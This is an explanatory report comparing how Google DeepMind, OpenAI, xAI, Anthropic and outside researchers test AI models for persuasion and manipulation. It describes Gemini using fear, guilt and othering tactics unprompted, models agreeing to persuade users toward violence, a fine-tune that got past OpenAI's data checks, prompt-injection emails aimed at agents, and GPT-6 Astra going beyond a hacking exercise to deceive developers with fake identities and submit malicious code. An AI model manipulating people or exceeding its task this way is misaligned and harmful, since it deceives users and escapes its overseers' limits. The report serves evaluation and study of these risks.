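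### Counting manipulative tactics

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight manipulative cues from the earlier scheme by El-Sayed and colleagues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- turning people against an outside group ("othering and maligning")
- making someone doubt their surroundings
- making someone doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
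- false urgency or scarcity

An LLM judge read every reply Gemini gave in the policy task and marked the cues it found. The researchers had checked the judge against people's verdicts on 499 replies from 271 conversations. Those replies all concerned policy, so the researchers didn't use the judge for finance or health.

Gemini's replies contained at least one cue 30.3% of the time with explicit steering and 8.8% of the time with non-explicit steering. Appeals to fear, attacks on outsiders and appeals to guilt were the most common in both groups. The 8.8% shows that a model given a goal will sometimes use such tactics without being told to, even when instructed not to deceive. How serious that is depends on the judge's standards, because a fair warning about a real danger can look much like an appeal to fear.

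The researchers also generated conversations in which another model played the participant. Gemini used more manipulative cues with these simulated participants than with real ones, probably because the simulated participants behaved differently. A developer that tested only with simulated participants would have overestimated how often Gemini manipulates people.

### What changed people's minds

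The table shows which comparisons produced a reliable difference, meaning one unlikely to be chance, across the three countries combined.

| Task | Strengthened belief | Flipped belief | Free commitment | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Both Gemini groups above cards | Both Gemini groups above cards | Both Gemini groups above cards | No reliable difference |
| Finance | Both above cards, explicit steering highest | Both Gemini groups above cards | No reliable difference | Both Gemini groups above cards |
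| Health | Non-explicit steering below cards | Explicit steering above both other groups | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

Gemini influenced opinions more consistently than actions. All six belief measures showed a reliable difference of some kind, compared with two of the six action measures. The effects were strongest in finance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a conversation may have helped people understand the technical details better than cards could. If so, some of the measured influence came from useful explanation.

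Telling Gemini to manipulate people seldom made it more successful. This explicit steering worked better than non-explicit steering at strengthening beliefs about investments and reversing beliefs about supplements. In the policy task, where the researchers also counted manipulative cues, explicit steering made no reliable difference to any measure.

The individual cues had mixed results too. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them where it attacked outsiders or made people doubt their surroundings. None of the cues had a reliable link to what people did. Gemini may have tried guilt more often on people who were already resisting, so the results don't show that guilt backfires. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to assign the tactics at random, one at a time.

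### India and the health task

Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US. Of 24 comparisons between India and one of those countries, 22 showed a reliable difference, whereas most comparisons between the UK and the US did not. In the policy and health tasks, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to sign, seek advice or part with money.

Akbulut and colleagues sensibly conclude that results from one region may not apply in another, but these figures don't prove that Gemini is more or less manipulative in India. When the researchers compared countries, they pooled the groups within each one and didn't test whether Gemini's lead over the cards differed between countries. Some of the gap may come from how readily people in each country sign petitions or change a survey answer, regardless of what they have just read. The policies also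 varied by country.

The strangest result came from the health task, where people who talked to Gemini under non-explicit steering were less likely to strengthen their beliefs than people who read the cards. The researchers offer two explanations. The health cards may have been unusually good because they took the form of reviews by focus group members, which may have appealed to people more than the investment analysts' views or search summaries on the cards in the other tasks. Gemini's safety training may also have made it cautious about health, so it stuck closely to the information in its instructions. Participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable in this task than in the other two.

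The second explanation would be a problem for Google DeepMind's danger level, which concerns what a model could do without safeguards. If safety training held Gemini back, the health result measures the model and its safeguards together, and someone who got around the safeguards might have more success. A helpful-only model would give a better estimate of the danger.

### How to read an odds ratio

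Google DeepMind reports efficacy as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of an event in two groups. The odds are the number of people the event happens to divided by the number it doesn't happen to. An odds ratio of 1 means the odds are the same in both groups.

Suppose that 20% of people who read the cards change their minds (an invented figure). The odds of changing are 20 divided by 80, or 0.25. If the odds ratio for the chatbot is 3.6, the odds among people who talked to it are 3.6 times as high, or 0.9. This means 90 people change their minds for every 100 who don't, which is 90 out of 190, or about 47%.

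In this example, an odds ratio of 3.6 therefore means that about 2.4 times as many people changed their minds (47% compared with 20%), not 3.6 times as many. The size of the effect also depends on how many people in the control group changed their minds. If only 5% had, the same ratio would imply about 16% in the chatbot group, a rise of 11 percentage points. If 50% had, it would imply about 78%, a rise of 28 points.

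The ratio also depends on what the control group reads. Better cards would lower it even if the chatbot were just as persuasive, which may partly explain the result in the health task. To judge an odds ratio, a reader needs to know what percentage of the control group changed their minds.

### Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind first used these tests in a release decision for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, four months before the larger study came out. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an experiment with 610 people in the UK, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Of these, 421 talked with a chatbot and 189 read cards. The chatbot had instructions to win people over to a set position, along with a list of manipulative tactics it was allowed, but not required, to use.

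Both Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, beat the cards on most measures. The company found no reliable difference between the two models. It said the results were not near its alert thresholds and concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the danger level.

The experiment found no reliable difference between the models, but an experiment of this size can miss a modest improvement. Even if 421 people talked to each model, which is a generous assumption, a gap of 5 percentage points could easily have been chance. The belief measures also use only some of the participants, since a person who already agrees with the chatbot can't switch to its view.

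The experiment was also narrow. It covered one country and measured action by petitions and donations, as the later policy task did. Akbulut and colleagues later found stronger effects in finance and different results in India, and they recommend testing a model in each high-stakes area where people are likely to use it. By that standard, the published experiment was not enough to rule out a problem with financial advice.

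Google DeepMind also measured how often its models use manipulative tactics, partly with simulated users. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when told to persuade and when told only to help the user reach a decision. The company saw no evidence that this made the model more effective and promised to keep monitoring it.

The increase had little effect on the release decision because the framework focuses on outcome harm, as EU law largely does. Akbulut and colleagues argue that developers should also measure and reduce process harm. The two positions don't strictly conflict, because the framework covers only severe harm and Google has other safety policies. But a model can become more manipulative than its predecessor without coming any closer to the danger level, as Gemini 3 Pro apparently did.

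Outside testers, whom the company doesn't name, sent about 75,000 prompts to an earlier, similar version of the model to see how malicious people might use it. The prompts covered subjects such as radicalisation, extremism and threats to democracy. The testers reported a low overall rate of overtly harmful replies, using their own automated classifier. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, is less reassuring. It reports that Gemini got worse while GPT and Claude improved. The 75,000-prompt test measured only what the model would write, so it can't confirm or contradict the experiment with 610 people.

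### Later Gemini models

Google DeepMind tested the next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in February 2026, mainly in its Deep Think mode, in which the model spends longer on a problem. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), "model card" being the company's name for a system card, reports a highest odds ratio of 3.6 for a change of belief, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. The company said this was below the alert threshold.

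The card omits the number of participants, the margin of error, the percentage of the control group who changed their minds, and which belief measure produced the 3.6. Reporting the highest figure is a cautious choice for a safety test, because it makes the model look as dangerous as the data allow. It is less useful for comparing models, because the highest of several uncertain estimates partly reflects luck, and two models with the same maximum may still differ on the other measures.

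Google DeepMind did not report a new manipulation test for Gemini 3.6 Flash, released in July 2026. According to *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), the model had no meaningful new abilities in the areas the framework covers, so the company relied on its assessment of Gemini 3.1 Pro. It did more testing only for hacking, where earlier models had already crossed the alert threshold.

The framework permits this. Its alert thresholds are meant to leave a "safety buffer", so that if one model stays below the threshold, models developed before the next regular test won't reach the danger level. Repeating an experiment with hundreds of people for every minor release would also be slow. But Gemini 3.6 Flash outperformed the model that Google DeepMind had tested in at least one area, scoring 49% on a test of long software projects, compared with 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The company believes that such gains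 in coding and computer use don't carry over to manipulation.

The UK experiments give some reason to doubt this, though it may well be true. They suggested that changing a model's post-training can make it more persuasive, which tests of coding or office work are unlikely to detect. A small experiment on the policy task alone would have been better evidence than an inference from a different model.

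Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, covers manipulation at much greater length than weapons or hacking. The assessment of manipulation against the danger level runs from page 41 to page 52, while chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons get about five pages and hacking gets two. The chapter also covers independent outside testing, and its conclusions begin on page 53. A separate chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on hacking and weapons but none on manipulation.

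### What outsiders can check

Google DeepMind does not give a number for the manipulation alert threshold in its framework, its report on Gemini 3 Pro or the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. There may not be a single number, because the framework allows the company to base a threshold on expert opinion and other information as well as test results.

Gemini 3 Pro had a maximum odds ratio of 3.6, and the company said its results were not near the thresholds. If the threshold is an odds ratio for belief change, it must be well above 3.6. In that case, the chatbot in the invented example could raise the share of people changing their minds from 20% to 47% and still not come close to the threshold.

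This may be reasonable, even though it sounds alarming. Some of those people may have crossed the midpoint by only a few points, on a subject they had barely thought about, and they may have changed back within weeks. The danger level requires severe real-world harm. To connect these shifts in opinion to that level of harm, Google DeepMind would have to estimate how many people a malicious user could reach, how long the effect would last and what those people would then do. Without that reasoning, even a published threshold would be hard to evaluate.

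Google DeepMind has been more open about its hacking tests. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in one set, which put it over the alert threshold. The company then reported that the model had solved none of 13 more realistic challenges from start to finish, and concluded that it was still below the danger level. Readers can follow that reasoning even if they disagree with the conclusion. No model in the Gemini 3 series reached the alert threshold in the manipulation tests, so people outside the company have not seen how it would respond if one did.

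However, outsiders can repeat much of the experiment. Akbulut and colleagues published their protocols and materials, including the arguments on the cards, and the code for their experimental platform is public. A university could run the policy task on a released Gemini model, add a follow-up a month later and publish the control group's results in full. It would need to pay several hundred participants and could not study any responses the model's safeguards blocked. It could report its own odds ratio, but would have to ask Google DeepMind whether the ratio was high enough to be a concern.

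## What do other AI developers test?

OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, used to test how persuasive its models were before releasing them, sometimes with human participants. It stopped treating persuasion as a severe risk in April 2025, and its system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, describes no persuasion test. xAI, which develops Grok, relies on a word game between two models to test persuasion. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has tested whether a model can run an influence campaign on simulated social media.

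### How OpenAI used to test persuasion

OpenAI's rules for severe risks are called the Preparedness Framework. The first version, from December 2023, covered persuasion alongside hacking, weapons of mass destruction and models acting on their own. OpenAI rated each model's risk in each area as low, medium, high or critical. It said it would not release a model rated above medium, according to the *Fortune* article *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025).

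In 2024, OpenAI measured whether people's political opinions changed after they read articles written by GPT-4o or talked to it. Under risk thresholds the company had set in advance, the model's text "marginally crossed into medium risk" and its voice was low risk, according to The Siasat Daily's *Latest AI model poses ‘medium risk’ for political persuasion via text*. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o reports that the model's text was no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but did better in 3 of 12 comparisons. In the voice study, which had more than 3,800 participants, conversations with GPT-4o had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person.

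These results are now out of date, since newer models beat even champion debaters in the UK's 2026 text experiments.

OpenAI used cheaper tests for its next models. In one, the model replied to posts from ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Human raters scored the persuasiveness of replies by models and by forum members from 1 to 5. OpenAI then calculated the probability that a randomly chosen model reply would score higher than a randomly chosen human one. For its best models in early 2025, that probability was about 80% to 90%.

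OpenAI described its models' persuasiveness as being in the top 80th to 90th percentile of humans. The comparison was with forum replies, many of which people had probably written quickly and without pay, so it doesn't show that the models were better than 80% of skilled persuaders. The raters also weren't the people whose opinions were at stake. They judged how persuasive a reply seemed, and a reply can seem persuasive to someone who already agrees with it.

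OpenAI also used its two games, MakeMeSay and MakeMePay. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, got a donation in 57% of its MakeMePay games against GPT-4o, often by asking for only $2 or $3 of the $100 GPT-4o had. This tactic makes more sense if success is measured by the number of donations than by the total amount donated. OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 as medium risk for persuasion. Less than two months later, it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework.

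### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), came out on 15 April. Under it, OpenAI closely tracks an ability only if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

- Plausible: there is a believable route from the ability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
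- Net new: nobody could have done the same thing, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm is immediate, or nobody can feasibly prevent it once it is under way.

Biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement met the criteria. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not, but didn't say which criteria persuasion failed.

The most obvious possible reason is severity. OpenAI's definition measures harm in casualties and money, so a campaign that swung a national election without killing anyone might not qualify, however much it damaged democracy. The risk is also hard to measure. The UK experiments can detect a shift in opinion of one percentage point, but nobody has a reliable way to convert that into the probability of a disaster. Google DeepMind has the same difficulty with its danger level.

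Persuasion fits the other criteria better. In 2021, a state would have needed a huge staff to hold a million individual conversations with voters, even though propaganda itself is much older. And although changed opinions tend to fade, an election result usually stands for years. On balance, OpenAI's decision applies its criteria fairly, and the real disagreement is about whether a safety framework should define severe harm so narrowly.

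It is harder to see why OpenAI didn't make persuasion a "research category". This second list is for abilities that fall short of the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, and OpenAI promised to develop better tests for them. The list includes nuclear weapons and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Persuasion would have fit well, since a lack of good measurements is one of the stated reasons for adding something to the list.

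OpenAI argued instead that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It said it would rely on its ban on political manipulation, its restrictions on campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. It also pointed to its work on technical standards and state laws that help people find out where content came from. It promised to keep studying its models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", but did not promise to test each new model.

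A little of the old category remains in "Long-range autonomy", an item on the research list. This covers models that can carry out a long attack without human direction, including "successful social engineering attacks when needed". Social engineering means tricking people into handing over passwords, money or access. OpenAI therefore still regards manipulating individuals as a possible step towards a severe harm such as a cyberattack.

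### Critics and defenders

Goldman and Kahn collected reactions from outside the company. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several think tanks, said it ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, and people living under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more generally that companies would stop prioritising a risk just as their models approached it.

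An AI safety researcher at another organisation, who asked not to be named, defended the change. He thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with disinformation. He also said that persuasion was hard to test before release, and vaguer and more ambivalent than the risk of a chemical attack. He was right that it is ambivalent. Goldman and Kahn note that researchers have used chatbots to make people question conspiracy theories, which most people would consider a good use of persuasion.

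His point about testing is now less convincing, because Google DeepMind has since tested Gemini 3 Pro on real people as part of its release assessment. The results of such a test are still hard to interpret, but it is clearly possible for a company of OpenAI's size to get them.

The most detailed objection came from the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He agreed that society needs to respond to persuasive AI but denied that this excused OpenAI from doing its part. He pointed to the first version's definition of critical risk, a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Such a model would be dangerous however society labeled its content. He also showed OpenAI's argument to the company's own model o3, which called it "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing". This is weak evidence, because chatbots often agree with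 the person asking.

### What the GPT-6 Astra card covers

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra reached the critical level for hacking and the high level for biological and chemical weapons, and stayed below the high level for AI self-improvement. Neither the main card nor its appendices on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and a product called dots describe a test of whether the models can persuade people or run influence campaigns.

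According to the card, OpenAI checks whether its models mislead users about their own work, for instance by not reporting that a search tool was broken. It also uses simulated users to test for emotional reliance. Neither test measures whether a model can change someone's mind.

OpenAI put much more effort into testing the reverse, whether outsiders can manipulate its models. It tested Dots, which are agents that work continuously for a user and can send texts, emails and Slack messages. In each of 100 test runs, OpenAI sent an agent 500 emails, 166 of which tried to trick it into actions such as forwarding private mail or diverting a payment. None of the 16,600 malicious emails succeeded. Human testers also posed as colleagues and found some weaknesses, which led OpenAI to change the rules on when an agent must ask for permission.

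These tests matter because an agent that falls for a scam can lose its owner's money. But an agent that writes to people all day can also influence them, and the appendix on dots doesn't describe any test of this influence.

The UK AI Security Institute observed manipulation by Astra while testing it on difficult hacking exercises. Everything outside the model was simulated, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the exercise and attacked outside targets. Its methods included creating fake identities to deceive software developers, and making useful contributions to a project to win their trust before submitting malicious code. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

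This is evidence about propensity, since nobody had told Astra to deceive anyone, but it is not strong evidence. The model often considered that the situation might be a simulation, and may have behaved differently as a result. The result also doesn't show that real developers would have been fooled. Still, it shows that a capable agent may start manipulating people simply because they are in the way of its task, which makes the subject hard to confine to elections and propaganda.

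OpenAI could test persuasion again with little new development, because it already uses helpful-only models in its biology tests and has designs and results from its earlier persuasion work. Its *Deployment safety* page lists publications later than the Astra card, including a card for GPT-6 Cyber and an addendum on GPT-6.1 Terra, so a persuasion test could have reappeared in one of those.

### Manipulation returns, without a test

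In May 2026, OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four major risks, along with hacking, weapons and loss of control over a model. It defines harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

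This framework counts incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as severe harm, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The two documents therefore don't contradict each other, although it looks odd for one company to list manipulation as a major risk in one and exclude it from the other.

The framework sets out three tiers of increasing danger for each of the other three risks, but none for manipulation. The third tier for hacking, for example, includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory" and says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk. It believes monitoring models after release may be a better remedy than testing them beforehand.

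When OpenAI decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it is supposed to review the tiers for each category, but manipulation has none. Google DeepMind also calls its manipulation level exploratory, yet it has a defined danger level, an alert threshold and an experiment, so the subject's immaturity can't fully explain why OpenAI's framework sets out none of these.

OpenAI's preference for monitoring makes most sense for coordinated campaigns. Hundreds of accounts that push the same story leave a pattern, and only the company that runs the service can see all of it. But monitoring starts after the public has the model. It also can't measure how much more persuasive a new model is, because the logs record what people typed, not what they ended up believing. Monitoring and testing measure different things, so OpenAI shouldn't give up testing just because monitoring is useful.

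### xAI and the codeword game

xAI still uses a test that OpenAI invented. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, measures harmful manipulation with MakeMeSay. One model, the attacker, receives a secret codeword and has to get another model, the defender, to say it. The attacker may not say the word itself. It loses if the defender guesses the codeword, or if 15 turns pass without the defender saying it.

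Suppose the codeword is "anchor". The attacker could start a conversation about sailing holidays and ask how boats stay in place overnight. If it asks too directly, the defender may realise what the game is about. A good attacker therefore has to plan ahead and hide its purpose, as a human manipulator does.

Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, compared with 13% for the older Grok 4. The defender was a version of Grok 3 Mini that doesn't reason before it answers. xAI said that Grok 4.20 "performs poorly" even though the game is a particularly simple test of manipulation, and concluded that the model does not pose a significant risk from advanced persuasion.

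This logic is reasonable, since a model that can't win an easy game seems unlikely to be very good at manipulation, but the score could be low for other reasons. The drop from 13% to 8% also may not mean much. xAI doesn't report how many games it ran, and a difference of 5 percentage points could easily be chance with 100 games per model, though almost certainly not with 1,000.

If the drop is real, the model might be less willing to deceive rather than less able. On a separate test that pressures models to lie, Grok 4.20 was dishonest 27% of the time, compared with 43% for Grok 4. A model trained to be more honest might be worse at a game that depends on hiding its intentions. xAI says it measured performance before adding safeguards, but it doesn't say whether this excluded the effects of honesty training. Claude Fable 5.1's refusals in the same game show that unwillingness can affect the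 score.

The choice of defender also affects the score. A stronger defender might detect the trick sooner, or it might follow a subtle hint that a weaker one would miss. Scores against Grok 3 Mini therefore can't be compared with OpenAI's old scores, which came from games against GPT-4o.

Most importantly, the game is a poor match for the danger xAI describes. In the card, xAI warns about models that are "superhuman at manipulating the beliefs of humans" and could be used for mass disinformation. Finding out whether a model is superhuman requires human scores, which xAI gives for most of its biology and chemistry tests but not for MakeMeSay. The UK experiments also suggest that chatbots change people's minds mainly by producing large numbers of factual claims. Doing that doesn't help an attacker in MakeMeSay, so a model could lose nearly every game and still be very good at arguing about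 taxes or immigration.

Grok 4.20 can run as a single agent or as a team of several, but according to the card, xAI tested only the single agent for manipulation. Grok 4.20 was also more willing than its predecessors to help with misuse when developer-level instructions encouraged it. In an automated audit, it followed such instructions 32% of the time, compared with 16% for Grok 4. Anyone setting up a propaganda bot would write instructions like these, so this result may be a better guide to the practical risk than the codeword game.

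### Anthropic's influence campaigns and election tests

Anthropic's best-known work on persuasion is a 2024 study, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. Participants rated how much they agreed with a claim, read a short argument for it by a person or a Claude model, and then rated their agreement again. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, the company's best model at the time, were about as persuasive as those by people. Newer models tended to be more persuasive than older ones.

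The most persuasive arguments came from models that were allowed to make things up. This seems to conflict with the later UK finding that telling a model to use made-up information didn't make it more persuasive. The formats may explain the difference. A single short argument has room for only a few points, so one striking invention could matter a lot, while a model in a long conversation can supply dozens of real facts.

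Anthropic was slow to turn this research into a safety rule. In October 2024, it acknowledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that highly persuasive models could be a risk. But it made no commitments about them, saying the ability wasn't well enough understood.

Anthropic has since developed a test in which a helpful-only model tries to run an influence campaign by itself on simulated social media. This is different from winning an argument, because a real campaign needs believable accounts, a consistent story and replies to whatever other users post. Until recently, paid staff had to do this work. If a model can do it alone, a small group could run a campaign that used to require an organisation.

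This approach answers part of OpenAI's case against testing before release. OpenAI gives influence operations as its example of a risk best handled by monitoring, but a developer can check in advance whether a model can run one unaided. The simulation can't show whether real people would believe the posts, or even notice them. Many real campaigns attract very little attention, so a model could complete every step and still influence nobody.

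Anthropic also tests how Claude handles election-related requests. In a process the company described in 2024, outside experts first looked for weak spots by asking Claude about subjects such as voting rules and trying to get its help with disinformation. Anthropic then used their findings to build large automated tests. These mainly measure accuracy and refusals, so they can show whether Claude refuses to write a fake notice about polling stations, but not how persuasive it would be if it argued for a candidate.

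### Other developers

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published safety frameworks in February 2025, but none made persuasion or manipulation a tracked danger. Meta concentrated on hacking and on chemical and biological weapons. Microsoft and Amazon covered those risks, nuclear threats, and models that act independently or automate AI research. The frameworks list the risks each company considers most severe, so the companies may still test persuasion.

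For Chinese models, the scores in the previous sections came from Shanghai AI Laboratory and not from the developers.

General ratings of AI companies don't help much with this subject, because a good mark for dangerous-capability testing may reflect thorough work on weapons and hacking but none on persuasion. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of July 2025 graded seven developers and found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial tests for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks, such as biological or cyber attacks. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework three months earlier.

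The table compares the four developers with the most public information. Anthropic's result comes from its experiment with human readers, which is older than its influence-campaign test.

| Developer | Manipulation in its safety framework | Test | Did people take part? | Example of a published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Yes, with a danger level and an alert threshold | Conversations compared with written cards | Yes | Gemini 3.1 Pro: highest odds ratio 3.6, below the alert threshold (February 2026) |
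| OpenAI | Dropped from one framework in 2025; named in another in 2026, without risk tiers | None described in the GPT-6 Astra card | In earlier tests | GPT-4.5: medium risk (February 2025) |
| xAI | Assessed under its framework | MakeMeSay | No | Grok 4.20: won 8% of games (April 2026) |
| Anthropic | Mentioned in 2024, without commitments | Written arguments; simulated influence campaign | Only for the written arguments | Claude 3 Opus: about as persuasive as human writers (2024) |

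## What do universities and independent evaluators test?

In experiments with human participants, university researchers have found that recent chatbots change more minds than campaign advertisements do. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, checks whether a model will try to talk someone into violence or other serious crimes, a test that needs no human participants. The best-known independent evaluators, METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, concentrate on other dangers.

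### How FAR.AI tests willingness

FAR.AI built its Attempt-to-Persuade Eval (APE) with researchers from several universities. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) argue that testing only whether persuasion succeeds misses part of the danger. An argument for joining a terrorist group might fail with nearly everyone and still do great damage if a chatbot repeated it to a million people. Researchers also can't ethically test such arguments on volunteers. APE therefore measures a model's propensity to attempt persuasion, rather than its success.

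The test uses 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories. Two categories are harmless, one containing plain facts and the other opinions such as "cake is better than pie". Three cover controversial issues, conspiracy theories and attempts to weaken human control of AI. The last covers acts that almost everyone condemns, namely physical violence, mass murder, torture, human trafficking and the sexual assault of children.

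The tester instructs the model to persuade a user that each statement is true. GPT-4o plays the user, who starts out disagreeing, with a belief between 0 and 20 on a 100-point scale. The conversation lasts three rounds, because longer ones tend to drift off the subject. After each of the model's messages, another copy of GPT-4o reads the conversation so far and decides whether that message was an attempt to persuade. A separate checker identifies refusals. The main results count only the model's first reply.

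The judge answers only yes or no. When the researchers asked it to grade the strength of each attempt out of 100, it gave the same few scores, such as 85, whatever strength they had told the model to aim for. Its yes-or-no verdicts matched the majority of three human labellers 84% of the time, and 77% on the extreme topics. With other judges and a different simulated user, GPT-4o's rate of attempts on extreme topics ranged from 56% to 74%. A gap of ten points between two models therefore means little, but many of the gaps FAR.AI found were much larger. Doubts about simulated users also matter less here, because the score doesn't depend on whether the user changes its mind.

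### Refusing to help but agreeing to persuade

In the first results, from August 2025, every model argued for the harmless statements. On the extreme topics, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet nearly always refused. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade the user about 30% of the time, and GPT-4o did so more than half the time.

Kowal and colleagues then turned the extreme topics into direct requests, such as asking for help planning a mass murder. GPT-4o refused all 100 requests, although it had tried to persuade a user in 59 of the 100 corresponding conversations. Its training had taught it to refuse to help criminals, but not to avoid persuading people to commit crimes. This is probably APE's most useful finding, because a developer that tests only direct requests would conclude that the model was safe.

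The refusals that did exist were easy to remove. The researchers retrained GPT-4o on harmful examples through OpenAI's own customisation service, getting past the checks meant to block such data. This cut the model's refusal rate from between 9% and 39%, depending on the type of crime, to no more than 2%.

FAR.AI tested newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published in February 2026. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never complied with requests to persuade on the extreme topics. They also refused 15% to 20% of the requests about conspiracy theories and undermining human control, which earlier models had hardly ever refused. But Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, including those about mass murder and child sexual abuse. Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied with 35% of requests on the same topics.

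Google already knew about the problem because FAR.AI had shown it the first results. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) reported that the latest Gemini 2.5 attempted persuasion on extreme topics at a rate more than 50 percentage points lower than earlier versions. Gemini 3 Pro reversed that improvement. Across a year of Gemini Pro releases, the rate went up and down with no clear trend, so Google may not have carried the earlier fix over to the next model.

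Gemini 3 Pro's result depends heavily on how long the model reasons before it answers. It tried to persuade the user on about 90% of the extreme topics with the low reasoning setting, but only about 25% with the high setting. FAR.AI left this out of its summary. Someone who wants propaganda can choose the low setting, so the 90% figure is the right one for judging misuse, but it doesn't describe the model in every use.

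### Why Google's outside testers found less

Google's safety report on the same model is much more reassuring, though both findings could be true. Google DeepMind reports that its outside testers got few "overtly harmful" replies to about 75,000 prompts about malicious uses.

FAR.AI gives a separate rate for its extreme topics, whereas Google describes a single rate for all the prompts. Suppose that 1,500 (an invented figure) of the 75,000 prompts asked the model to talk someone into violence, and that it complied every time but answered the rest safely. The overall rate would be only 2%, even though the model had failed on every request of the kind FAR.AI uses.

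The requests may also have differed in form. If most of the 75,000 prompts asked for direct help, a model like GPT-4o would have refused them and passed, even if it would readily try to persuade someone. Google doesn't describe the prompts in enough detail to show whether this happened.

The two tests also count different things. APE counts any attempt to persuade, including a gentle reply that sympathises with the user's objections and then questions them, which a classifier that looks for overtly harmful text might not flag. The outside testers also used an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, which could matter a great deal because FAR.AI's results varied so much between Gemini versions.

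Google could clear this up by publishing the rate for requests to persuade people towards violence. For now, FAR.AI's result is better evidence about that risk, because outsiders can examine its method and run its code.

FAR.AI also disagrees with Google about whether Gemini 3 Pro is more persuasive than its predecessor. Google found no reliable difference, but FAR.AI points out that the estimated odds that people would change their beliefs roughly doubled, and concludes that the newer model is most likely more persuasive. That is a fair reading of the averages, but some of the margins of error covered almost the whole chart, so the experiment is weak evidence either way.

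### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

FAR.AI's tests can't show which model would convince people. The most useful university study of that question is *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, by Chen, Kalla and Le (2026). The three Yale researchers ran two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

The first experiment, in August 2025, had 12,988 participants. Some talked to a chatbot that argued for letting immigrants living in the US illegally pay the lower in-state rate for college tuition. Others watched a video advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds in which a person argued for the same policy, and a third group watched an unrelated video. Compared with the third group, the share of people who supported the policy was 13.5 percentage points higher among those who saw the advertisement and, on average,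 20.3 points higher among those who talked to a chatbot. Google's results are also based on shares of people, but the UK experiments measured average shifts in opinion, so their results aren't comparable with these.

Other participants talked to a chatbot that argued against raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. The researchers had planned to show an advertisement on this issue too, but a technical fault left the page blank. They instead used a result from one of their earlier studies, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. By that estimate, an advertisement changes 5.9% of people's answers, compared with 13.6% for the chatbots.

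The second experiment, in November 2025, had no advertisements, so the claim that chatbots beat advertising rests on one direct comparison, on one issue. The chatbots also had more time to persuade people. A typical conversation contained about 600 words from the chatbot, several times what anyone can say in a one-minute video. The finding is still important because a similar study by some of the same researchers had found no difference between an older Claude model and human advertisements.

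The November experiment tested four models on 6,157 people, and each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. The researchers gave half the chatbots a plain instruction to persuade and gave the other half the facts prompt that had worked best in the UK study. The table shows, in percentage points, how many more people took the chatbot's side than in the control group.

| Model | Both prompts | Plain prompt | Facts prompt |
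|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

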